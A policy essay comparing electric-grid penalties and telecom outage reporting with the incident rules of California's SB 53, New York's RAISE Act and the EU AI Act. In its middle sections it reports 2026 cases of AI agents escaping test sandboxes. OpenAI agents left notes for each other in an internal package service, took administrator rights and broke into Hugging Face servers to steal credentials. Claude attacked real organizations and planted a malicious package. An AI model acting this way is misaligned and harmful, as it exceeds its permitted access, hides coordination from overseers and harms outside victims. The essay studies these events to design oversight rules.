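The highest figure was the legal maximum of $1 million per violation per day, which Congress set in 2005. eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2026) lists the current maximum, after inflation adjustments, as $1,584,648. That amount dates from January 2025. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that agencies could not calculate the next increase because a lapse in government funding had left no consumer price data for October 2025.

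If the whole table rises in proportion to the maximum, the range for the branch is:

$12,000 × 1.584648 ≈ $19,000
$625,000 × 1.584648 ≈ $990,000

The top of this range is about 52 times the bottom, so the regional entity has a lot of discretion. It picks a base figure by considering how much danger the violation posed and how large the company is. It then raises the figure for aggravating factors, such as repeated violations, concealment or intent, and lowers it for mitigating ones, such as self-reporting, cooperation or a good compliance program. Suppose it starts at $200,000, adds 25% because the company had a similar violation two years ago, and then takes off 40% in credits:

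$200,000 × 1.25 × 0.60 = $150,000

The legal maximum for 20 days would be:

20 × $1,584,648 = $31,692,960

The utility therefore pays less than half of 1% of what the law allows. These percentages are invented, but real cases end in similar sums. In 2025 Orange and Rockland Utilities, which serves suburbs north of New York City, agreed to pay $102,000 for violating FAC-008, the standard for calculating how much power each piece of equipment can safely carry. Certrec's *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000* mentions that the utility had no formal process for training the responsible engineers. The utility had reported the violations itself, cooperated throughout and had no relevant history of violations, and it also received credit for admitting them.

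Nearly all cases end in a settlement. NERC posted 1,025 violations in its public penalty spreadsheets between 2011 and 2020, and only 44 had no settlement, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*.

NERC then sends the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) a notice of penalty containing the facts, the standard, the sanction and the record of the case. The company has 30 days to ask for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. If neither acts, the penalty stands. If the company asks for one, FERC normally has 60 days to respond, and it can confirm, change or cancel the penalty or return the case to NERC. FERC's staff read every monthly batch of notices, but by 2025 the commission had re-examined the full facts of only one case, a $52,000 penalty that it upheld in 2015.

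### The largest penalties

The best-known penalty followed a blackout in Florida on February 26, 2008. An engineer looking for a fault at a substation in Miami had switched off two layers of automatic protection. When the equipment short-circuited, nothing isolated it quickly, and the disturbance spread. The grid lost 22 transmission lines and about 4,300 megawatts of generation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement, for many years the largest under Section 215. It paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and spent the other $5 million on improving reliability. The settlement was about 0.2% of the utility's annual revenue.

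Even an overseer can break the rules. WECC used to both enforce the standards on the western grid and run the control rooms that monitored it. After a 2011 blackout in southern California and Arizona, WECC and the company that took over its control rooms agreed to a $16 million settlement. Only $3 million of that was a penalty, and the rest paid for improvements.

In January 2019 NERC proposed a $10 million penalty for 127 cybersecurity violations by a group of related companies. NERC kept their names secret to avoid helping attackers, though news reports identified the group as Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities. No blackout had occurred. NERC rated 52 of the violations as minimal risk, 62 as moderate and 13 as serious, but concluded that together they posed a serious risk because many had lasted a long time and the companies had repeated the same failures.

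Other recent penalties are much smaller. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves $2.2 Million Penalty for PG&E* covers a penalty against the Californian utility that FERC chose not to review. *FERC Approves $110K Penalties in RF* (Mann, 2025) reports a total of $110,000 for two power companies, and *AEP, Springdale to Pay $180K in NERC Penalties* (Mann, 2026) reports $180,000 for two others. The public cases understate the annual total because NERC has filed cybersecurity penalties confidentially since 2020. Confidentiality protects power companies from hackers but prevents outsiders from judging how NERC punishes the most common kind of violation.

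Reliability penalties are so low because the regulator has little to justify a huge fine. Most violations save the company only the cost of the work it skipped, and they seldom cause a blackout. The legal maximum is not the reason, since the same daily limit applies to market manipulation, for which FERC has demanded far more. In April 2026 it ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to pay $1.1 billion over alleged fraud in an electricity market, as Drum reported. That sum includes the return of profits, and a regulator can add up the payments involved in a fraud.

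### From penalizing every violation to ranking them by risk

In its first years, NERC handled trivial violations almost the same way as dangerous ones. Even a minimal-risk violation with no fine required a settlement, a mitigation plan, proof that the company had carried out the plan, and copies of the original evidence. Companies and regional entities reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and a backlog soon built up.

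In October 2009 NERC filed 564 older, mostly minor penalties at once. Of these, 541 were for zero dollars, and the other 23 totaled $91,000. FERC accepted the filing and agreed that the amount of paperwork should match the importance of the violation. It later compared the minor cases to parking and speeding tickets.

Since 2011 NERC has used a shorter process called "find, fix, track and report" for lesser violations. The company corrects the problem, and the violation is recorded as a line in a spreadsheet. NERC (2024) counted 3,554 violations resolved this way. In 2014 NERC added the compliance exception, for minimal-risk violations that it records but does not penalize. Companies with good internal controls can also log their own minor violations instead of reporting each one. Monitoring now varies in intensity too, so a small wind farm no longer faces the same audit as a major transmission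 operator.

The main argument for this approach is that investigators have limited time. An engineer who spends a week documenting a late training record cannot spend that week examining a badly protected control room. Companies may also admit more mistakes if small ones don't lead to formal cases. Cases seem to be moving faster, since RTO Insider reported that the backlog fell by nearly half in 2025. But a shorter backlog doesn't show that the grid is safer. In 2014 FERC said it was difficult to gauge the direct benefit to reliability, and ten years later it was still ordering NERC to develop better measures.

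The main complaint is that minor violations may escape scrutiny. For this reason, FERC has repeatedly stopped NERC from relaxing its oversight further. In 2015 it insisted that NERC publish compliance exceptions and that a company's controls be reviewed before the company could keep its own log. In 2017 it refused to extend compliance exceptions to moderate-risk violations. In 2022 it refused to let NERC drop the minimum audit frequency for the companies that run the grid, or replace monthly reports of compliance exceptions with occasional samples. FERC said these changes would prevent it from reviewing much of NERC's enforcement.

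The 127-violation case supports FERC's caution. Only about a tenth of the violations were individually serious, so a review of only those would have missed most of the pattern. A regulator can waive the fine for a small mistake and still require a record of it. For AI developers, such records might show that one company repeatedly gave agents more access than its rules allowed, even if no single case caused harm.

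NERC is also introducing abeyance periods for some new standards, during which companies can share early mistakes without fear of a penalty. An AI regulator would have even more reason to do this, because its first standards would be less tested than NERC's. But it should probably exclude deliberate violations and those that endanger people, or developers could treat the abeyance period as permission to ignore the rules.

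### What the AI laws can charge

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes certain false or misleading statements about risk, doesn't report a safety incident on time, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down.

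The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €30 million could be fined half its turnover. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. The Commission has held this power only since August 2026 and had not fined a frontier developer by early December.

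The table applies each law's maximum penalty to a single violation lasting 30 days. The EU would base a fine imposed in 2026 on 2025 revenue, which was about $13 billion for OpenAI. Duke Energy's revenue is roughly $30 billion a year. The AI laws do not cover Duke, but its column shows how much of a burden the same sum would be for a large utility.

| Law | Maximum | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Share of Duke's revenue |
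|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | $47.5 million | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.008% | 0.003% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.008% | 0.003% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | 3% ($390 million) | 3% ($900 million) |

OpenAI took in $1 million of revenue about every 40 minutes in 2025. Its revenue has grown since, so the maximum American penalties are now even smaller relative to it, while the EU maximum will rise with the company's sales. A prosecutor in California could try to count several violations in one episode, for example one for each misleading statement. But SB 53 has no daily penalty like the one in the grid rules, so a developer that leaves a violation uncorrected for a month does not automatically owe more.

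A fine deters a company that weighs only money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the violation. Suppose a developer could release a model a week early by skipping required tests, and would earn an extra $50 million. SB 53's $1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain. Nor would the grid's daily maximum, which comes to about $11 million for a week. The EU's maximum for OpenAI would be enough if the chance of paying it were above:

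$50 million ÷ $390 million ≈ 13%

However, the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a single week's violation. If it charged a tenth of that amount, or $39 million, the violation would still be profitable even if it were certain to be detected. A penalty clause for frontier AI should therefore let the regulator take away the profit from a violation before adding a fine, as FERC did in the American Efficient order.

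Besides fines, a public case could deter a developer by driving away customers or leading to lawsuits. Power companies report most of their violations even though the fines are small, but this is weak evidence that small fines would work for AI, because power companies have less to gain from breaking the rules. A utility with a local monopoly rarely wins customers by skipping a relay test, and state regulators usually stop private utilities from adding a penalty to customers' bills. A frontier developer, by contrast, can gain a great deal by releasing a model before its rivals.

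The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. SB 53 requires no outside audit, so California's attorney general has to rely mainly on published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers and the press. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer that refuses access. Raising California's maximum penalty would help less than it seems if nobody could check whether a developer had followed its safety framework.

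### Orders and restrictions

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) can do more than fine a company. FERC's rules allow limits on a company's activities, functions or operations, and a public watch list of major violators. FERC can also order a company to comply when it is about to break a standard. In practice, the most common remedy is a mitigation plan, which may cost the company more than the fine. FERC's settlements have also required specific investments in reliability, as in the Florida case.

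These alternatives are especially useful when a fine would fall on the wrong people or cannot be imposed. A city-owned utility has no shareholders, so its customers or taxpayers pay any fine. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 does not authorize fines against federal agencies, which leaves orders and public criticism as the main ways to make a federal power agency comply.

A utility's customers usually have no other supplier, so regulators rarely order it to stop operating. Disconnecting a large utility could also start a cascading failure. A regulator that loses confidence in a utility's control room would normally transfer the control room's duties to another qualified operator while the lines stayed in service.

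An AI regulator would have more choices. It could freeze a developer's next release, bar the developer from using an untested model internally, reduce agents' access to the company's network, or place an outside monitor in the company at the developer's expense. None of these would cut off existing customers. A delayed release could also cost the developer far more than any fine in the American laws.

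The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, while SB 53 gives California no power to block one. Withdrawal also penalizes the model's users, so a regulator will probably hesitate to order it unless the danger is serious. Narrower restrictions would be easier to impose early, and a developer would have more reason to take them seriously.

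## Reporting outages and safety incidents

A regulator can freeze a release or send in an outside monitor only once it knows that something has gone wrong, and the company involved usually knows first. Telecom rules therefore require carriers to report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) while they are still repairing them. The new AI laws adopt this idea but set a much higher threshold of harm before a developer has to report. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's servers, and California decided that its law did not require a report.

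### The 900,000 user-minute test

Part 4 of the FCC's rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, covers telephone, cable and satellite carriers, companies that carry calls over the internet, and companies that run the signalling networks that set up calls. Firms that only make or sell equipment do not have to report. The rules define an outage as a "significant degradation" in a user's ability to make and keep a connection, so a carrier may have to report a service that still partly works.

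The general threshold has two parts. The outage must last at least 30 minutes, and it must potentially affect at least 900,000 user-minutes, meaning the number of users multiplied by the length in minutes. The FCC worked through the simplest case when it published the rule in the Federal Register (2004):

30,000 users × 30 minutes = 900,000 user-minutes

| Users | Duration | User-minutes | Must the carrier report? |
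|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 minutes | 900,000 | Yes |
| 29,000 | 30 minutes | 870,000 | No |
| 2,000 | 7.5 hours | 900,000 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 minutes | 20,000,000 | No, because it is too short |

The FCC's older rule covered only outages that affected at least 30,000 customers, so a small town could lose phone service all day without anyone having to report it. The newer rule multiplies the number of users affected by the length of the outage in minutes, so it also covers long outages in small towns. It still excludes outages shorter than 30 minutes, even very large ones.

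A wireless carrier can't easily count the people near a failed tower, so it estimates how many might have been affected by multiplying the number of disabled sites by its average number of users per site. A carrier with 10 million users and 8,000 sites averages 1,250 users per site, and reaches the reporting threshold if 24 sites fail for half an hour. Because the estimate includes everyone who might have been affected, it doesn't depend on the time of day.

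Most carriers have 120 minutes after discovering a reportable outage to notify the FCC. The notification needs only the company's name, the time the outage began, a brief description, the effects, the area and a contact. The carrier must file an initial report within 72 hours, including everything it knows by then. A final report is due 30 days after discovery, and the person who files it swears that it is true and complete. A carrier that reported by mistake can withdraw its earlier filings. Internet-calling companies have 24 hours to give notice of most outages and do not have to file an initial report.

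### Emergency calls and disasters

Carriers must report some outages regardless of how many users they affect. These include cases where the equipment that routes 911 calls stops processing them for 30 minutes, and certain outages at major airports, military bases and nuclear plants. Carriers must also warn an affected 911 center directly, by phone and in writing, within 30 minutes of discovering the problem, and send an update within two hours of the first warning. The 988 suicide and crisis line gets the same warnings. Direct warnings let a 911 center tell the public to use another number without waiting for the FCC to read a report.

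Reporting outages one by one works badly in a hurricane, when many networks fail together, so the FCC created a separate Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS) after Hurricane Katrina. The Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025) explains that the FCC activates DIRS for particular areas. Carriers there then report the state of their equipment every day and don't have to file in the ordinary system, NORS, while they do. The FCC publishes daily totals without naming carriers. Participation was voluntary until February 20, 2025, when it became mandatory for wireline, wireless, cable and internet-calling companies.

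The FCC has since been simplifying the disaster reporting system. In September 2025 it clarified which NORS duties are suspended while the disaster system is active, though carriers still have to warn 911 and 988 officials (Federal Register, 2025). The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (2026), adopted in May, replaced ten worksheets with one form and lets carriers report "no change since yesterday" with one click. It also ended the final disaster report, exempted resellers without network equipment, and extended the reporting duty to public safety networks such as FirstNet, which AT&T runs for emergency workers. According to tlp.law's *FCC Publishes Report and Order to Modernize DIRS in Federal Register* (2026), the end of the final report and the reseller exemption took effect on June 30, but the FCC had not set a date for the public safety networks.

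Small carriers complained that the same few engineers had to fill in the reporting forms and repair the towers. An AI developer's incident team would likewise have to report an incident while fixing it, which is a good reason to keep the first notice very short.

### What happens to the reports

The FCC keeps outage reports confidential because they may reveal which building or cable an attacker could hit to do the most damage, and because carriers don't want competitors to use their failures in advertising. The public could read the reports until 2004, when the FCC made them confidential because of security concerns after the September 11 attacks.

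Government agencies with access to the filings may pass details to others only during a specific emergency, and the recipients must destroy their copies afterwards. Agencies may publish totals only if the totals combine data from at least four companies and nobody can use them to identify any company.

The FCC's staff study the reports for trends and promote practices that might prevent a repeat, and an industry committee on network reliability does similar work. In 1997, Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an analysis of two years of reports, which were public at the time. He found that overloads caused only 6% of the outages but 44% of the lost customer-minutes, because each one affected so many people for so long. Simply counting outages would have made overloads seem a low priority. Outside researchers can't repeat that study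 with today's filings, which aren't public.

### The AT&T outage of February 2024

Early on February 22, 2024, an AT&T Mobility employee connected misconfigured equipment to the live network during routine maintenance. This triggered a protective response that disconnected every customer's device. AT&T took almost two hours to undo the change. Full service took at least 12 hours to return because millions of phones tried to register again at once, overwhelming the systems that admit them to the network.

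The FCC's investigators published their findings in July. The outage affected more than 125 million devices in all 50 states, blocked more than 92 million calls and stopped more than 25,000 calls to 911. If every device had been cut off for the full 12 hours, the total would have been:

125 million × 720 minutes = 90 billion user-minutes

If every customer affected by the AT&T outage had been without service until it ended, the outage would have been 100,000 times the reporting threshold. The real figure was lower because some customers regained service sooner. Investigators found that nobody had properly reviewed the network change beforehand, AT&T had not tested it adequately, and the network lacked safeguards to stop one error from spreading. AT&T added controls within two days.

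The case shows that confidential reports don't prevent a public investigation. It gives less reason to think that public investigations prevent later outages. T-Mobile had a 12-hour nationwide outage in 2020, in which more than 20,000 calls to 911 failed, and the FCC publicly explained how a network problem had spread in that case too. Four years later, AT&T still had not applied basic checks to a routine change.

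### Whether reporting reduces outages

The evidence that reporting outages makes networks more reliable is thin. The Government Accountability Office found that wireless outages caused by storms, accidents and other physical events rose from 189 in 2009 to 1,079 in 2016. This increase doesn't show that reporting failed, because carriers were building far more towers and the weather varied. Nobody can compare the American record with that of an otherwise identical network whose owners didn't report outages.

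Reporting has a clearer benefit as a source of evidence than as a way to prevent incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, argues that such laws should produce the facts that later rules will need, since policymakers otherwise have to choose between acting without evidence and acting late. The telecom record better supports this more modest aim.

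### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require frontier developers to report incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers a detailed way to comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC Part 4 | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, or a threat to emergency calls and other special services | 2 hours, 72 hours and 30 days for most carriers | FCC | Presumed confidential |
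| SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Exempt from public-records requests, with anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Close to California's |
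| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information |
| EU code of practice | As in the Act | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | The AI Office | As in the Act |

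The AI laws differ from the FCC's rules more in what triggers a report than in when it is due. A carrier must report a large loss of service even if no one is hurt, while an AI developer mostly reports after serious harm. The main exception is SB 53's clause on deception. It applies only if a model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

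The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a wider definition of a safety incident. It also covered a model acting without a user's request, the escape of a model's weights, and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The version negotiated with the governor moved towards California's definition, which made the two states' rules more uniform but much less useful for detecting near misses in New York.

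### The escapes of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training and testing got out of their sandboxes. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that had internet access. In May, some agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and others tricked it into fetching web pages for them. By late June, agents had administrator rights over it.

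OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security alert led responders to a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit weaknesses in software. The responders found agents using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

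The agents were stuck on very hard tasks and went looking for the answers. On July 10, one found 14 working passwords, or access tokens, for Hugging Face accounts that someone had left in a public dataset. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, stole credentials and downloaded private software.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
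|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | The public, but not which model was responsible |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the stolen Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| July 24 | Anthropic finds three break-ins by its own models, the earliest from April | Anthropic |
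| July 27 | Anthropic gives notice | Its testing partner and the organizations it can reach |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full technical report | The public |

The software developer Simon Willison notes that Hugging Face described the attacker's model as "still not known" in its first statement. OpenAI (2026) also added to its findings as it investigated, reporting a week after its first disclosure that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the same incident.

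Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which machines that were supposed to be offline had a working internet connection, because the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation, and it attacked real organizations as if they were part of the exercise. In one case it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials Claude then stole.

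On August 5, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both disclosed further cases of AI agents escaping their tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). In one, an agent invented identities to plant malware. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that the British tests involved agents built on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

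*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's view that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's wording makes that view plausible, since nobody died or was injured, the damage was far from catastrophic, and the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

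### What a two-hour notice would have changed

If the FCC's deadlines had applied to OpenAI, but only for break-ins at other companies, the clock would have started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The regulator would have heard that day, one day before the public did. The notice would have achieved little, because Hugging Face had already detected and contained the attack. On the same assumption, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23, the EU code's five-day deadline on July 25 and California's 15-day deadline on August 4. OpenAI announced the incident voluntarily on July 21, before all three of these deadlines.

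The result changes if the reporting trigger is an agent defeating a control meant to contain it. OpenAI opened its first security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5. Under a two-hour deadline, a notice would have been due by 21:50, more than five days before the agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers. If the June 27 alert had counted, the regulator would have known two weeks before the extraction. The trigger therefore matters far more than whether the deadline is two hours or two days.

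An early notice might still have failed to stop the attack. The leaders of OpenAI's July 5 response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and an official reading a five-line notice would probably have understood less. The 72-hour report might have helped more. It would have been due on the evening of July 8, hours after the agents regained internet access. The relevant facts were spread among different people at the company, and a question on the form about earlier related events might have led someone to find the team that had seen the same behavior in May.

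Anthropic's case exposes a different weakness, which is that a reporting deadline counted from discovery does not cover the time before anyone notices an incident. Anthropic found its incidents on a Friday and told the affected organizations on the Monday. A duty like the one carriers owe to 911 centers would have removed that delay, at least for the organizations it could reach. But the earliest break-in dated from April, and nobody noticed for three months. Carriers rarely have this problem because customers complain when their phones stop working, whereas neither of the two organizations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed the break-in. An AI reporting rule therefore also needs a duty to look for incidents, for example by reviewing the records of every high-risk test within a week.

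### A specimen reporting threshold

User-minutes suit telephone outages because the harm grows with the number of people cut off and how long the outage lasts. They could also work for AI outages, with a higher threshold. For a chatbot with 300 million users, 30,000 people is one user in 10,000, so the FCC's threshold would produce many reports about minor glitches. But the July break-in interrupted no service, so no threshold based on user-minutes would have triggered a report.

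A rule for dangerous events could instead depend on which boundary an agent crossed. Call it INC-001-1, in the style of the specimen standard for model weights:

| Class | Trigger | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An agent enters an outside system without its owner's permission, or a complete copy of the weights leaves the developer's control | To the regulator and any identifiable victim within 2 hours | 72 hours and 30 days |
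| B | An agent gets past a control meant to contain or monitor it, with no known entry into an outside system | To the regulator within 24 hours | 72 hours and 30 days |
| C | An agent attempts either, and the last remaining control stops it | A monthly count | Details on request |

All the reporting deadlines run from when the developer discovers the event. An event's class does not depend on its cause or on the agent's motives. Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That distinction matters for fixing them, but it makes no difference to the company whose database an agent has copied.

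| Event | User-minutes lost | Class | First notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access, late May | 0 | B | One day later |
| OpenAI links an alert to agents in a test, June 27 | 0 | B | June 28 |
| OpenAI finds agents controlling Artifactory, July 5 | 0 | B | July 6 |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face, July 20 | 0 | A | Within 2 hours |
| Anthropic finds three break-ins, July 24 | 0 | A | Within 2 hours |
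| A chatbot fails for 10 million people for an hour | 600 million | None | Under a separate outage rule |

The specimen passes this test partly because it was written with hindsight. Class B is also the easiest part to overload, because agents often take shortcuts that their instructions forbid, and reporting every one would bury the serious cases. The rule should cover only controls on a regulator-approved list, such as network isolation, credential limits and agent monitoring. If developers chose the list alone, they could report less by keeping it short.

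This trigger still wouldn't cover some dangers. A model could give a user workable instructions for a biological weapon without entering anyone's system, so the law would need another trigger based on the failure of safeguards against the most serious misuse. Developers also can't see everything that agents do inside customers' networks, so large business customers might need to be required to report to the developer.

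### Counting near misses

Class C is based on the grid's N-1 rule, which requires operators to act as soon as one more failure would cause serious trouble. On May 8 an agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Less than three weeks later, others succeeded by the same general method. If anyone had been looking for such attempts, the first would have counted as a near miss, 64 days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

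A count means little without the number of opportunities. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that led to unauthorized access:

141,006 ÷ 6 = 23,501

The six runs amount to about one in 23,500. Four of them hit the same organization, so the company reported three incidents. A reporting rule has to specify which number to file. A sensible rule would treat events with one cause as one incident and also record the number of runs. Otherwise, a developer with thousands of cooperating agents could report either one incident or thousands.

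Comparing companies would still be risky, because a developer that searches its records carefully will find more near misses than one that doesn't, and a public ranking would penalize it for searching. Aviation has addressed a similar problem since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots and others. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. AI near misses could get similar protection, provided it excluded Class A events and deliberate violations.

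Public databases can't replace reports from AI developers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, in which an AI system caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026) is the monitor's entry on the July disclosure. The distinction is useful, but the monitor relies on published news, so it could not have listed the April break-in before Anthropic announced it.

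### Confidentiality and public scrutiny

The case for secrecy is strongest in the first few days. The agents in July used several zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, and an immediate public report could have helped criminals exploit them. Secrecy can also protect victims, which is why Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts. Fear of lawsuits could also make companies less frank, and a developer's lawyers may advise it to disclose less in its next technical report. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and soon served a subpoena. The attorney general sued the company in November, arguing that poor safeguards had led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

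The events of July are nevertheless a good argument for making incidents public. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had gone public, and found three break-ins it had not known about. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, House members had introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). If OpenAI had instead reported confidentially, neither the review nor the bill would have followed unless the regulator had passed on the warning.

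A regulator could do part of this job without naming anyone. Within a day of a Class A notice, it could send every developer a technical alert, much as NERC alerts power companies, and order them all to search their own records. In July, that search depended on Anthropic's initiative. Following the model of the FCC's disaster system, the regulator would activate the order for a particular kind of failure, collect a short daily report from each developer, and deactivate the order when the search was complete.

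The FCC's rule that published totals must combine data from at least four companies would work badly for AI. There are about five frontier developers, so an agency following the rule could seldom publish anything, and readers would guess which company's incident explained any unusual number. California's anonymous yearly summaries will have the same problem.

A better rule would keep the first notice and the 72-hour report confidential, then publish a summary of every Class A event, naming the developer, when the final report is due. The regulator could delay publishing details of an unpatched flaw and leave out victims' names. Class B reports could stay confidential for longer, but independent researchers should be able to study them under a duty of secrecy. Telecom carriers' reports have been closed to outsiders since 2004, which is one reason it is still hard to tell how much good the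 reports have done.

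## Requiring continuity of service, and deciding when shutdown comes first

A carrier can file every outage report on time and still leave its customers without service for days. Other laws require utilities to keep serving people. Similar laws for AI would have to let a developer switch off a dangerous model.

### What utilities owe their customers

Under Section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community until the FCC certifies that the public will not suffer. The carrier must notify its customers, who can object. The FCC seldom refuses. For years its rules have treated most applications as granted after 31 or 60 days unless the agency steps in, and in 2025 it proposed making old copper lines even easier to retire. The duty covers landlines and internet calling, but not mobile or broadband service.

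States can be stricter. In 2024 California's regulators rejected AT&T's request to stop being a carrier of last resort, a company that must offer basic phone service to anyone in its area who asks.

Electric utilities' duty to serve customers comes from state law, not Section 215. Many state commissions also set targets for the number and length of power cuts. Massachusetts can fine a utility up to 2.5% of its annual transmission and distribution revenue for missing its targets.

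Two NERC standards come closer to a continuity duty. TPL-001 applies the N-1 criterion years in advance. Planners simulate the loss of each line, transformer and generator, and must show that the system would stay stable. In most cases they can't rely on cutting off any customers except those connected directly to the failed equipment. EOP-005 requires transmission operators to have a plan for restarting the grid after a blackout, and to check at least every five years that the plan would work. The standard sets no deadline for restoring power.

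No American law imposes similar duties on frontier developers, so their customers have only the protections in their contracts. Notice before withdrawal would be the easiest duty to copy, since an auditor can compare the date of notice with the date of withdrawal. Planning for the loss of one element would be harder, because the element most likely to fail may be the model itself, and a backup copy would have the same flaws.

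### Measuring lost service

State regulators usually measure interruptions with the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI), the number of minutes that the average customer spends without power in a year. Suppose a utility has 100,000 customers. A storm cuts off 20,000 of them for 90 minutes, and later a transformer failure cuts off 5,000 for four hours:

(20,000 × 90) + (5,000 × 240) = 3,000,000 customer-minutes
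3,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 30 minutes

The numerator is the same quantity as the FCC's user-minutes. Dividing it by the number of customers lets a regulator compare large and small utilities.

Technology companies more often use availability, the percentage of the time that a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% availability is down for:

8,760 × 0.001 = 8.76 hours

| Availability | Downtime in a year |
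|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours |
| 99.5% | 43.8 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |

The US Energy Information Administration estimates that the average American customer loses power for about two hours a year, excluding major events such as hurricanes. A 99.9% uptime target would allow an AI service more than four times as much downtime. In 2024, when several hurricanes hit, the average including major events was about 11 hours, slightly worse than 99.9% uptime.

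Averages can hide a serious failure. If a chatbot with 300 million users cut off 100,000 hospital staff for a week, its SAIDI would rise by:

(100,000 × 10,080) ÷ 300,000,000 ≈ 3.4 minutes

A regulator would therefore need a separate figure for critical users. It would also have to define downtime, because an AI service can be running and still fail its users by refusing ordinary requests or giving worse answers than the day before.

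### The record of AI services

On June 10, 2025, many requests to ChatGPT failed for more than ten hours after a routine operating system update caused a large number of OpenAI's servers to lose their network connections. The cause was similar to that of AT&T's 2024 outage, when a routine change also reached the live network without adequate checks.

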